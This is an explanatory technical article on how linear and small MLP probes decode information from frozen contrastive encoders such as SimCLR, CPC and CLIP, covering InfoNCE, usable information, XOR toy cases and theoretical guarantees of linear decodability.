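# Linear and small-MLP probes on contrastive representations: testing how easily their information can be decoded

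## Background: frozen contrastive features and the two probes

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabeled data. The network, or encoder, turns an input such as a photograph into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the representation or features. Training adjusts the encoder's weights so that two altered copies of one photograph get similar vectors and copies of different photographs get dissimilar ones. To test whether a photograph's content can be identified from these features, researchers usually keep the encoder's weights frozen and train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict the label from the features.

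Two kinds of probe are common. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe, which is a simple neural network, first passes the features through a layer of nonlinear units. When the MLP probe recovers a label that the linear probe misses, the features may encode the label in a form that no weighted sum can recover. How far that inference holds depends on how the encoder was trained and how the probes were used.

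### Contrastive training on one photograph

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple method for learning image representations. The training program makes two versions of each photograph, called views. For each view, it crops a random patch, resizes it, randomly distorts its colours and sometimes blurs it. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, one view might show the muzzle in washed-out tones and the other the hind legs with a blue cast. The colour distortion is important because patches of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart, so an encoder trained on crops without colour distortion could match them by colour and learn little about the objects they show.

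The encoder, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional image network), turns each view into a representation $z$ of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, maps $z$ to a vector $u$ of 128 numbers, and training compares the views by these shorter vectors. (In the SimCLR paper's own notation the representation is $h$, and $z$ is the head's output.) The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

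$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

An encoder could get a perfect score for the two dog views by giving every photograph the same vector, so training also needs negatives, which are views of other photographs. SimCLR takes them from the same batch. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views. For each view, the other view of the same photograph is the positive, and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views are negatives. A batch of 4,096 photographs therefore gives each view 8,190 negatives.

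The loss goes by the name InfoNCE and comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018). For one view with $K$ negatives, in the form that SimCLR uses, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(u,u^{+})/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(s(u,u^{+})/\tau\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(s(u,u^{-}_{k})/\tau\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the head's output for the view in question, $u^{+}$ its output for the other view of the same photograph, and $u^{-}_{1}$ to $u^{-}_{K}$ its outputs for the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that a classifier assigns to the right partner among $K+1$ candidates. He, Fan and colleagues (2019) describe the loss this way in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised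 Visual Representation Learning*.

Suppose a batch has four photographs, so $K = 6$, and a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 to every negative. At $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction is about 0.45 and the loss is about 0.79. At $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction rises to about 0.998 and the loss falls to about 0.002. If all seven similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log 7$, about 1.95, at any temperature. Training averages the loss over all the views in the batch and adjusts the encoder and the head together to lower it.

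A low loss $\mathcal{L}$ implies that the two views the model matches share information. Their mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one view reduces uncertainty about the other. For $N$ candidates (one positive and $N-1$ negatives), van den Oord and colleagues derived the bound $I \geq \log N - \mathcal{L}$. The bound does not guarantee that the shared information includes the dog's breed, and it puts no condition on the form in which the features carry the information.

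After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep $z$. A linear classifier on $z$ was more than ten percentage points more accurate than one on the head's output. They suspect that the head, which the loss trains to produce the same output for both views, discards properties that vary between views, such as colour or orientation. In an experiment that supports this, they added random rotations to the training views and then trained small MLPs to classify which of four rotations an image had. The MLPs were right 67.6 percent of the time on $z$ and 25.6 percent on the head's output, where chance is 25 percent. So a probe's accuracy depends a good deal on whether it is trained on $z$ or on the head's output.

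### Contrastive methods and their relatives

Several well-known methods use the InfoNCE objective and differ mainly in what they treat as a view and where they get negatives. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC, 2018) works on sequences. Given a summary of a speech recording so far, for example, the model has to pick out the true continuation from among segments taken elsewhere. MoCo (He et al.) keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches and uses them as negatives, so the number of negatives does not depend on the batch size. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes these vectors, which keeps old and new ones comparable.

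*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and the caption replaces the second view. Captions are a kind of human supervision, so CLIP is not label-free in the way SimCLR is. Its projection is also linear, while SimCLR's head has a hidden layer.

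Other methods learn from two views without negatives, so they need another way to prevent collapse, in which every input gets the same vector. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) trains one network to predict the output of a second, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. VICReg and Barlow Twins use the loss to prevent collapse, as Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. VICReg penalises any coordinate whose spread across the batch falls below a set minimum and pushes the covariance between different coordinates towards zero. Barlow Twins pushes the correlation between each coordinate's values in the two views towards one and all other correlations towards zero.

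Masked autoencoders don't use pairs. They hide a large share of an image's patches, for instance 75 percent, and learn by predicting the missing pixels. A probe result for BYOL or a masked autoencoder is not evidence about contrastive training, even though papers often group all these methods as self-supervised learning.

### The frozen encoder and the form of the probes

When an encoder is frozen, training changes only the probe's weights, so the labels do not influence the features. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, also trains the encoder on the labels. Fine-tuning tends to give higher accuracy, but it can compensate for poor features and so hide their faults. Radford and colleagues therefore prefer to test fixed features with linear classifiers, which are too inflexible to compensate in this way.

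The linear probe has the form that Alain and Bengio (2016) used in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

The matrix $W$ holds one row of weights for each class and $b$ one constant for each class, so $Wz + b$ is a list of class scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The MLP probe inserts a step:

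$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\right)$$

$W_1$ and $b_1$ produce a new list of numbers, the hidden layer, whose length the experimenter chooses. The function relu replaces every negative number in that list with zero, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ turn the result into class scores. Without relu, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. An MLP with one hidden layer is also called a "two-layer MLP" because it has two weight matrices.

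A toy example shows how a hidden layer can help. Let two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each take the value 1 or −1, and let the label be "yes" when they agree and "no" when they differ. The features determine the label, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. An MLP probe with two hidden units can classify all four. One unit computes $\mathrm{relu}(z_1 + z_2)$ and the other computes $\mathrm{relu}(-z_1 - z_2)$, so their sum is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ.

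The linear probe is also easier to train reliably. Fitting it with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so it has no poor local minima. Fitting an MLP probe is generally not convex, and two runs from different starting weights can end at different accuracies.

### Running the comparison

The experimenter first passes every labelled item through the frozen encoder and stores the resulting vectors. This step takes the most compute, but every probe can use the same vectors. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) therefore trains each type of probe at 25 hyperparameter settings simultaneously. The experimenter then splits the labelled items into a training part, a validation part for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a test part held back until the end. Both probes train on the same vectors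 and labels. The probe gap is the MLP probe's accuracy on the test part minus the linear probe's.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a paper on changes to the InfoNCE loss, uses a typical procedure for linear probing. It fits the probe on 80 percent of the labelled training images, picks hyperparameters on the other 20 percent and reports accuracy on a separate test set. For each encoder, it averages the results of five probes trained with different random seeds to reduce the effect of chance in any single run.

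*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 128 units. It is closely matched to the linear probe in most respects, with the same data splits, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. However, the paper reports each probe's best test accuracy from checks made every 500 steps. This lets the test data influence the choice of stopping point and probably inflates both accuracies slightly.

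### Why the form of the information matters

Alain and Bengio brought linear probes into use for studying neural networks. They fitted a probe at each of a series of layers in image classifiers trained with labels. In a ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent after the last block, even though later layers cannot contain more information about the class than earlier ones, because a layer can only pass on information it received. They attributed the drop to the network reorganising information into a form that is easy to compute with. Similarly, a printout of an image file's bytes contains everything in a picture of a lion, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the picture.

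The same distinction matters in practice to anyone who uses a frozen encoder. CLIP can classify images with no further training by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of the class names. This comparison is a linear classifier, so it cannot use information that only an MLP can extract. A user who can train an MLP still needs labelled examples to teach it the nonlinear step, and may have only a few per class.

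The comparison between linear and MLP probes on contrastive features goes back to the CPC paper. Adding a single hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy at recognising speech sounds from 64.6 to 72.5 percent, and van den Oord and colleagues remarked that not all the encoded information was "linearly accessible".

Researchers still run this check for the same reason, but an MLP probe does not always recover much more than a linear one. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examines whether CLIP's text features preserve spatial relations, such as which object is to the left of which. A linear probe on the last layer scored only 0.066. An MLP probe, used to test whether the relations were encoded nonlinearly, raised the score to just 0.086, while a linear probe on a bare list of the caption's words reached 0.359. The figures come from a single random seed, but the gap is large, and the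 paper concludes that the encoder had lost the relations by its last layer rather than storing them in a nonlinear form.

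## What a gap between the probes measures

Features can determine a label exactly and still be useless to a linear probe. Mutual information measures how much a decoder of unlimited power could learn about the label from the features, while usable information measures how much a specified kind of decoder, such as a linear probe, could learn. A gap between two probes is a difference in usable information and gives only one-sided evidence about mutual information.

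### Mutual information and invertible recoding

Let $Y$ be the label of a randomly drawn item and $Z$ its feature vector. The entropy of the label,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

measures in bits how uncertain the label is to someone who has not seen the features. A yes/no label with equal chances has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with 1,000 equally common classes has about 9.97 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the features. Mutual information is the difference:

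$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$$

It is 0 when features and label are independent and $H(Y)$ when the features determine the label.

Now let a function $t$ recode the features so that different vectors always get different codes. An inverse $t^{-1}$ then recovers the original vector. By a standard result, the data processing inequality, no function of the features can hold more information about the label than the features do. Applying this to $t$ and then to $t^{-1}$ gives

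$$I(Z;Y) \;\geq\; I(t(Z);Y) \;\geq\; I(t^{-1}(t(Z));Y) = I(Z;Y),$$

so all the terms are equal and the recoding has changed nothing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this argument on the language model BERT and reached an awkward conclusion. As long as BERT gives different sentences different features, those features contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. The same goes for an image encoder that never maps two photographs to the same vector. It keeps everything the pixels reveal about a dog's breed, whether or not its training was any good.

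Mutual information therefore doesn't measure how hard a label is to decode. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of assigning every sentence a unique integer. These integers have the same mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's features do, but they would make poor features. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of PNG compression, which loses no information, although a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels.

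### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does depend on the decoder. It starts from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of decoders that the experimenter allows. Each decoder $f$ takes a feature vector and returns a probability for every label. It can also predict without features, an input written $\varnothing$. The best log loss that the family can reach or approach is

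$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right]$$

with the features, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ without them. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop from one to the other:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) = \text{best loss without features} - \text{best loss with features}$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, the best one predicts the true probabilities and usable information equals mutual information. Write $I_{\text{lin}}$ for the value with linear probes and $I_{\text{MLP}}$ for the value with MLP probes. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family can never raise its best log loss. To turn this into an ordering of the informations, the families also need the same loss without features. The constants $b$ in the probes take care of that: with all weights at zero, they can match the class frequencies,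 which gives a loss of $H(Y)$ for either kind of probe. It follows that

$$0 \;\leq\; I_{\text{lin}} \;\leq\; I_{\text{MLP}} \;\leq\; I(Z;Y) \;\leq\; H(Y).$$

The ordering of $I_{\text{lin}}$ and $I_{\text{MLP}}$ also requires the MLP family to include every linear probe. It does if the features are bounded and the hidden layer has at least one unit per class. Each unit can then compute one of the linear probe's class scores plus a constant large enough to keep the sum positive, so the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged and the output layer can subtract the constant. A hidden layer of 128 units is too narrow to do this for 1,000 classes, and such an MLP can perform worse than a linear probe even with perfect training.

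Because $H(Y)$ cancels, the gap in bits is simply a difference between two losses:

$$I_{\text{MLP}} - I_{\text{lin}} = H_{\text{lin}}(Y\mid Z) - H_{\text{MLP}}(Y\mid Z)$$

Rotating, stretching or shifting the features does not affect the gap between the probes, because the first layer of either probe can undo any invertible change of this kind. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, treat this stability as a requirement for a sensible probe. They prove that the only finite-dimensional linear spaces of score functions that meet it are polynomials up to a fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. So only a nonlinear recoding of the features can change the gap between the best probes of each kind, although the scale of the features can also matter if training penalizes large weights.

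### The XOR example in bits

The earlier toy example, in which the label depends on whether two features of +1 or −1 agree, shows how the quantities can differ. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely, and write the label as the product $y = z_1z_2$. If −1 counts as true, this is the logical function XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The label has an entropy of 1 bit and the features determine it, so the mutual information between the features and the label is 1 bit.

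For two classes, the linear probe amounts to logistic regression. It computes a score $s = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + b$ and pays a log loss of $\log_2(1+e^{-ys})$. Over the four equally likely combinations, the values of $ys$ are

$$w_1+w_2+b,\quad -w_1+w_2-b,\quad w_1-w_2-b,\quad -w_1-w_2+b,$$

which sum to zero whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of $ys$, so its average is at least its value at the average, $\log_2(1+e^0) = 1$ bit. Zero weights achieve exactly 1 bit and any other choice does worse. Logistic regression therefore settles on zero weights, gives both answers a probability of one half and is right 50 percent of the time. Its usable information is 0 bits.

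Yet a straight line can get three of the four combinations right, for 75 percent accuracy. The score $s = z_1+z_2-1$ is positive only when both features are +1, and its one mistake is the case where both are −1. Its log loss is about 1.44 bits, worse than a coin flip's 1 bit, because it makes that mistake with a confident score of −3. Multiplying the score by 0.1 lowers the loss to 1.005 bits, but no rescaling brings it below 1.

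The MLP probe with two hidden units does not have this problem. The sum $h$ of its units is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ, so the score $c(h-1)$ gives $ys = c$ in all four cases. At $c = 5$ the loss is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches zero as $c$ grows. Accuracy is 100 percent and usable information is 1 bit.

So even with two binary features, how well a linear probe does depends on whether we measure accuracy or log loss. The accuracy gap is 50 points if the experimenter fits the linear probe by log loss and 25 points if they search for the most accurate line. The log loss gap is 1 bit.

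Replacing $z_2$ with the product $z_1z_2$ keeps the mutual information at 1 bit, because multiplying the two new features recovers $z_2$. But the linear probe can now read the label directly from the second feature, so its usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit and the gap disappears. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) draws the general lesson that two encoders' representations may appear different when compared using a limited decoder and identical when compared using a more flexible one.

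A quadratic probe, the next step in Lee and Kondor's hierarchy, can form the product $z_1z_2$. On 2,048 features, a full quadratic probe would need about 2.1 million coefficients per class, compared with 2,049 for a linear probe, so Lee and Kondor use a compressed version. On a word-agreement task in language models, the compressed probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than linear probes on AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which chance is 50.

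*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a similar case in a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the probes had to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour depends on whose stone it is and which colour is to move, two yes/no facts that combine as in XOR. The network was not contrastive, but with any encoder, relabelling the same items can remove a gap between the probes without changing the features.

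### What a probe's log loss reveals

Let $q(y\mid z)$ be the probability that a trained probe gives to label $y$, and $p(y\mid z)$ the true probability. The probe's expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y\mid Z)\right] = H(Y\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\right]$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the truth is $p$, and it is never negative. Subtracting both sides from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on mutual information:

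$$I(Z;Y) \;\geq\; H(Y) - \text{log loss}$$

Pimentel and colleagues derive the bound this way, and *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) applies it to speech models. If a probe for 1,000 equally common classes has an expected loss of 2 bits, the features hold at least 7.97 bits about the class. Software usually reports the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. The bound applies to the expected loss on new items, so training loss can't be used to calculate it.

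A high loss, however, doesn't show that the features lack information about the label, because the KL term may account for all of it. The gap between the probes measures part of this term. $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the same for both probes, so the linear probe's KL term exceeds the MLP's by exactly the gap in bits. If the gap is 1 bit, the linear probe fails to extract at least 1 bit of label information that the features contain.

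Researchers disagree about how to interpret that shortfall. For Pimentel and colleagues, probing estimates mutual information, so the experimenter should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, and the linear probe's shortfall is estimation error. Choi and colleagues also keep mutual information as the target. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the choice of probe family is a hypothesis about the form in which the features encode the label, and that estimating mutual information is not the goal. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP probe in effect adopts Hewitt's view, because the purpose of the comparison is to measure the shortfall. But Pimentel and colleagues are right that one hidden layer with enough units can represent practically any function. "One hidden layer" is therefore a loose description of how easy a label is to extract, and a reported gap means little without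 the layer's width.

Most papers report accuracy, which is only loosely tied to bits. Choi and colleagues prove that a probe with 75 percent accuracy on a balanced yes/no label can show at most 0.75 bits. Accuracy sets no useful minimum on the bits, as the XOR line demonstrates. Log loss and accuracy disagree more mildly in Choi and colleagues' speech experiments, where, for the early layers of the network, fine-tuning the later layers gave a better log loss than a linear probe but slightly worse accuracy.

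### How encoding can raise usable information

The data processing inequality means that an encoder's features can't have more mutual information with a label than its input has, but they can have more usable information. Xu and colleagues compare a text with its encrypted version. Unlimited computation can turn either into the other, so both have the same mutual information with the text's topic. For a realistic language-processing program, though, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information, and decryption creates it. A good encoder similarly makes the information in pixels usable. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully says that features create no new information and only make existing information more usable.

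Choi and colleagues observed the effect in XLS-R, a speech network with 24 layers. They cut recordings into single words, averaged each layer's features over the word and trained probes to identify it among 76 words. The linear probe's estimate of the information rose towards the middle layers and then fell, although the true amount cannot rise from one layer to the next. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units gave higher estimates than the linear probe at the layers they compared, and fine-tuning the rest of the network gave even higher estimates. They infer that the later layers retain the word's identity in a nonlinear form. When they probed for phonemes, the linear estimate did not fall in the later layers, so the pattern depends on the task.

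An encoding can make even XOR linearly decodable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network whose hidden units allow a linear readout of both an input and the XOR of two inputs, with readout weights of up to about 13 for the XOR and up to 4 for the single input. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights would favour the input over the XOR. Such a penalty in effect shrinks the family of decoders, so two experimenters who both report a "linear probe" may be measuring different quantities if their penalties differ.

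### The four possible outcomes

The linear and MLP probes can both score high, both score low, or differ in either direction. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* reports all four outcomes in one set of experiments on CLIP's text encoder. The probes were trained to identify a colour or spatial relation in a caption, then tested on captions edited to change it. Each probe's score is the share of edited captions it classified correctly, minus the share expected by chance. The MLP probe had two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units.

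| Features | Label | Linear | MLP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, last layer | colour | 0.292 | 0.319 | both high |
| CLIP, layer 2 | spatial relation | 0.045 | 0.214 | linear low, MLP high |
| CLIP, last layer | spatial relation | 0.066 | 0.086 | both low |
| Word counts | spatial relation | 0.359 | 0.218 | linear above MLP |

"High" is relative here, because a perfect score for colour would be about 0.92 and even a linear probe on the caption's word counts reaches only 0.359. One reason is that an edit leaves the nouns unchanged. Nouns are correlated with colours, so they bias the probe towards the original colour.

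When both probes score high, the label is linearly decodable and the hidden layer adds little. This may not be due to the encoder, since the colour words were already in the caption. Running the same probe on a simple baseline, such as word counts, and subtracting that score from the encoder's shows how much more accessible the encoder has made the label.

A low linear score with a high MLP score suggests that the features encode the label nonlinearly. At layer 2 the MLP does about as well on CLIP's features as on word counts, and by layer 10 its advantage is gone. Inferring nonlinear encoding from the gap requires a linear probe trained to predict the label. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also uses the term "probe gap" and interprets a large gap as nonlinear encoding, but its linear score comes from a language model's own output layer. If that layer doesn't use the direction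 that encodes a label, the gap would be large even if a trained linear probe could decode the label perfectly.

If the MLP family includes every linear probe, its best probe should do at least as well in log loss as the best linear probe, provided the training and test items come from the same distribution. When a linear probe scores higher, the likely causes are an MLP that is too narrow, too little data, poor training, or a measure other than log loss. Another likely cause in the CLIP experiment is a change in distribution, since the probes were trained on original captions and tested on edited ones.

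The result is hardest to interpret when both probes score low. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* uses a further test to support its conclusion that information about the relation is lost in CLIP's last layer. A linear probe scores 0.933 out of a possible 0.938 at the position of the relation word, rather than on the vector that summarises the caption, so the encoder encodes the relation but barely carries it into the summary. Still, the summary vectors of original and edited captions differ slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, and a decoder of unlimited power could probably tell them apart. "Lost" can therefore only mean that decoders of a practical size can't recover the information.

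A larger decoder sometimes succeeds where a smaller one fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of language model and task in which adding a vector to the model's internal activations can steer it towards the right answer. The model's own output layer, applied to those activations, recovered the answer in 61 combinations, and a version that also rescaled each feature recovered it in one more. A two-layer MLP added another five. In the remaining five, every decoder failed although steering still worked, with accuracies between 0.46 and 0.90. Without the MLP, an experimenter would have found nothing in ten combinations and been wrong about five of them. Even with the MLP, low scores from both probes show at most that decoders up to a certain size, trained on a certain amount of data, did not find the label.

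## Mathematical results: when contrastive training makes a label linearly decodable

A contrastive loss does not use labels, so any proof that a linear probe can decode a label from contrastive features must assume something about how the label relates to the paired views. The published theorems differ mainly in that assumption. Most of them start from the features of an encoder with the lowest possible loss.

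### What the InfoNCE optimum makes linear

Van den Oord and colleagues worked out this optimum when they introduced the loss. In their model, CPC, one of $N$ candidate targets is the true continuation of a context. Write $z$ for the context's features, on which the probes will later train, and $t$ for a candidate. The true continuation comes from the distribution $p(t\mid z)$ and the other candidates come from $p(t)$, the distribution of targets in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the true one is

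$$\frac{r(t_i,z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(t_j,z)}, \qquad r(t,z)=\frac{p(t\mid z)}{p(t)}.$$

The model gives each candidate a positive score and divides it by the sum of all the scores to get the probability that the candidate is the correct one. The loss is lowest when the scores are proportional to the density ratio $r$, and van den Oord and colleagues point out that this holds for any number of negatives. The factor of proportionality, $k(z)$, can differ between contexts because it cancels in the division.

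CPC uses the score $\exp(v(t)^\top W z)$, where $v(t)$ is the target's vector and $W$ a learned matrix. The exponent is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $z$ for a fixed target and linear in $v(t)$ for a fixed context. If training reaches the optimum exactly, then

$$v(t)^\top W z = \log r(t,z) + \log k(z).$$

Subtracting this equation for a target $b$ from the same equation for a target $a$ removes $k(z)$:

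$$\log\frac{p(a\mid z)}{p(b\mid z)} = \big(v(a)-v(b)\big)^\top W z + \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. So no decoder of $z$ can do better than a linear probe at identifying which of two given continuations is more likely.

Most labels, however, are not targets. A phoneme, for example, is a property that many different stretches of sound share. Suppose the label $y$ depends on the context only through the target. Its probability is then

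$$p(y\mid z)=\sum_t p(y\mid t)\,p(t\mid z)=\frac{1}{k(z)}\sum_t p(y\mid t)\,p(t)\,\exp\!\big(v(t)^\top W z\big).$$

This is a sum of exponentials, and its log odds are generally not linear in $z$. They are linear if all targets with the same label have the same vector $v(t)$, but the loss does not guarantee that.

The sum looks like an MLP probe with one hidden unit per target, an exponential in place of relu, and an output layer that adds up the units. The factor $1/k(z)$ is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label is most probable. The resemblance gives a theoretical reason why a hidden layer may help on InfoNCE features, although the formula could require a very wide one.

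The derivation also requires the features to have enough dimensions for a bilinear form to match $\log r$. In SimCLR, the loss compares the outputs of a nonlinear projection head, so the result applies to those outputs, not to the representation that researchers usually probe.

### Views that are redundant for the label

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, prove a guarantee for labels by working with the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. They assume that either view alone predicts the label nearly as well as both views together. If the label is a dog's breed, two crops of a photograph meet this condition when each shows enough of the dog to identify the breed. At about the same time, Lee and co-authors studied a method that reconstructs one view from the other, and assumed instead that the views are nearly independent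 once the label is known.

Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the mean squared differences between the best prediction from each single view and the best prediction from both. Tosh and colleagues consider an indirect way to predict the label from a view $x$, which is to infer the other view $x'$ and then predict the label from that:

$$\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X']\;\big|\;X=x\,\big]=\sum_{x'}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x']\,p(x')\,r(x',x)$$

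They prove that the mean squared difference between $\mu(x)$ and the best prediction from both views is at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2})^2$. If both $\varepsilon$ values are 0.01, the bound is 0.04.

The formula for $\mu(x)$ is a weighted sum of density ratios, and the weights don't depend on $x$. So if the ratio is bilinear, $r(x',x)=\psi(x')^\top\phi(x)$, then $\mu(x)$ is a linear function of the features $\phi(x)$ and a linear probe can compute it. The ratio can be written this way with $m$ features if the two views are independent given some hidden variable with $m$ values. The features can then be the probabilities of those values given $x$. For other hidden variables, Tosh and colleagues show that there are $m$-dimensional features whose squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

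InfoNCE with the CPC score makes $\log r$ bilinear, so this guarantee doesn't carry over directly. Tosh and colleagues also analyse a workaround from an earlier paper, *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020). The workaround samples views as landmarks and describes each new input by its estimated density ratio with every landmark. If the model outputs the log ratio, computing these features requires exponentiating it, the nonlinear step that a linear probe on the original features lacks.

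### Pairs from one class and clusters of views

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, make a stronger assumption and get a simpler bound. They suppose that the data consist of hidden classes, that a positive pair is two independent draws from one class, and that the later classification task uses the same classes. With one negative $x^-$, the loss for a view $x$ and its partner $x^+$ is

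$$\ell\big(f(x)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big), \qquad \ell(a)=\log_2(1+e^{-a}).$$

Because $\ell$ is convex, replacing $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ with the average vectors of their classes cannot raise the expected loss. After the replacement, the formula is the loss of a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between two class averages. With probability $q$, the positive and the negative come from the same class. The averages then cancel and the loss is 1. Rearranging gives

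$$L_{\text{linear}} \;\leq\; \frac{L_{\text{contrastive}}-q}{1-q},$$

where $L_{\text{linear}}$ is the average loss over tasks with two classes. As an illustration, take 100 equally common classes, so $q=0.01$, and a contrastive loss of 0.2. The bound is about 0.19. Every misclassified item costs at least 1, so the linear classifier gets at most 19 percent of items wrong on average.

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They drew positive pairs from the same labelled class, as their assumption requires. A linear probe averaged 93.2 percent accuracy on two-class tasks. It reached 36.9 percent on all 100 classes at once, a task the theory doesn't cover.

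The converse of the bound is false, because an encoder can make classes linearly separable and still have a high contrastive loss. Arora and colleagues give an example with two classes of one point each. One available encoder separates the classes along one axis but also gives both points a large component along another. A linear probe can give that second axis zero weight, but the component still affects the contrastive loss, which depends on the whole inner product. Training therefore picks an alternative encoder that maps every input to zero, so no probe can recover anything from its output.

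Two crops of the same dog photograph are also far from independent draws from the set of dog pictures. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the independence assumption for finer classes, such as a particular type of car, but a probe for broader labels then has to group several of these hidden classes together.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) drop the independence assumption in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. They treat every possible view as a node in a graph and weight the edge between two views by the probability that they form a positive pair. Two photographs of similar dogs might have no view in common but still be connected through a chain of other photographs. The guarantee requires many connections within each class and few between classes.

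Their loss differs from InfoNCE:

$$L_{\text{spec}}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x'))^2\big]$$

Multiplying out the square shows that, up to a constant, the spectral loss equals the mean squared difference between $f(x)^\top f(x')$ and the density ratio $r(x',x)$ over independent views. The loss thus fits a bilinear form to the ratio itself, the property on which the redundancy argument is based.

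If $d$-dimensional features minimise this loss, the linear probe's error is at most a constant times $\alpha/\nu_{d+1}$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate of the best guess at a photograph's label from one of its views, and $\nu_{d+1}$ is an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the graph is. This eigenvalue is close to zero if the graph nearly splits into $d+1$ disconnected pieces. A small bound therefore requires views that rarely obscure the class and at least as many feature dimensions as there are nearly separate clusters.

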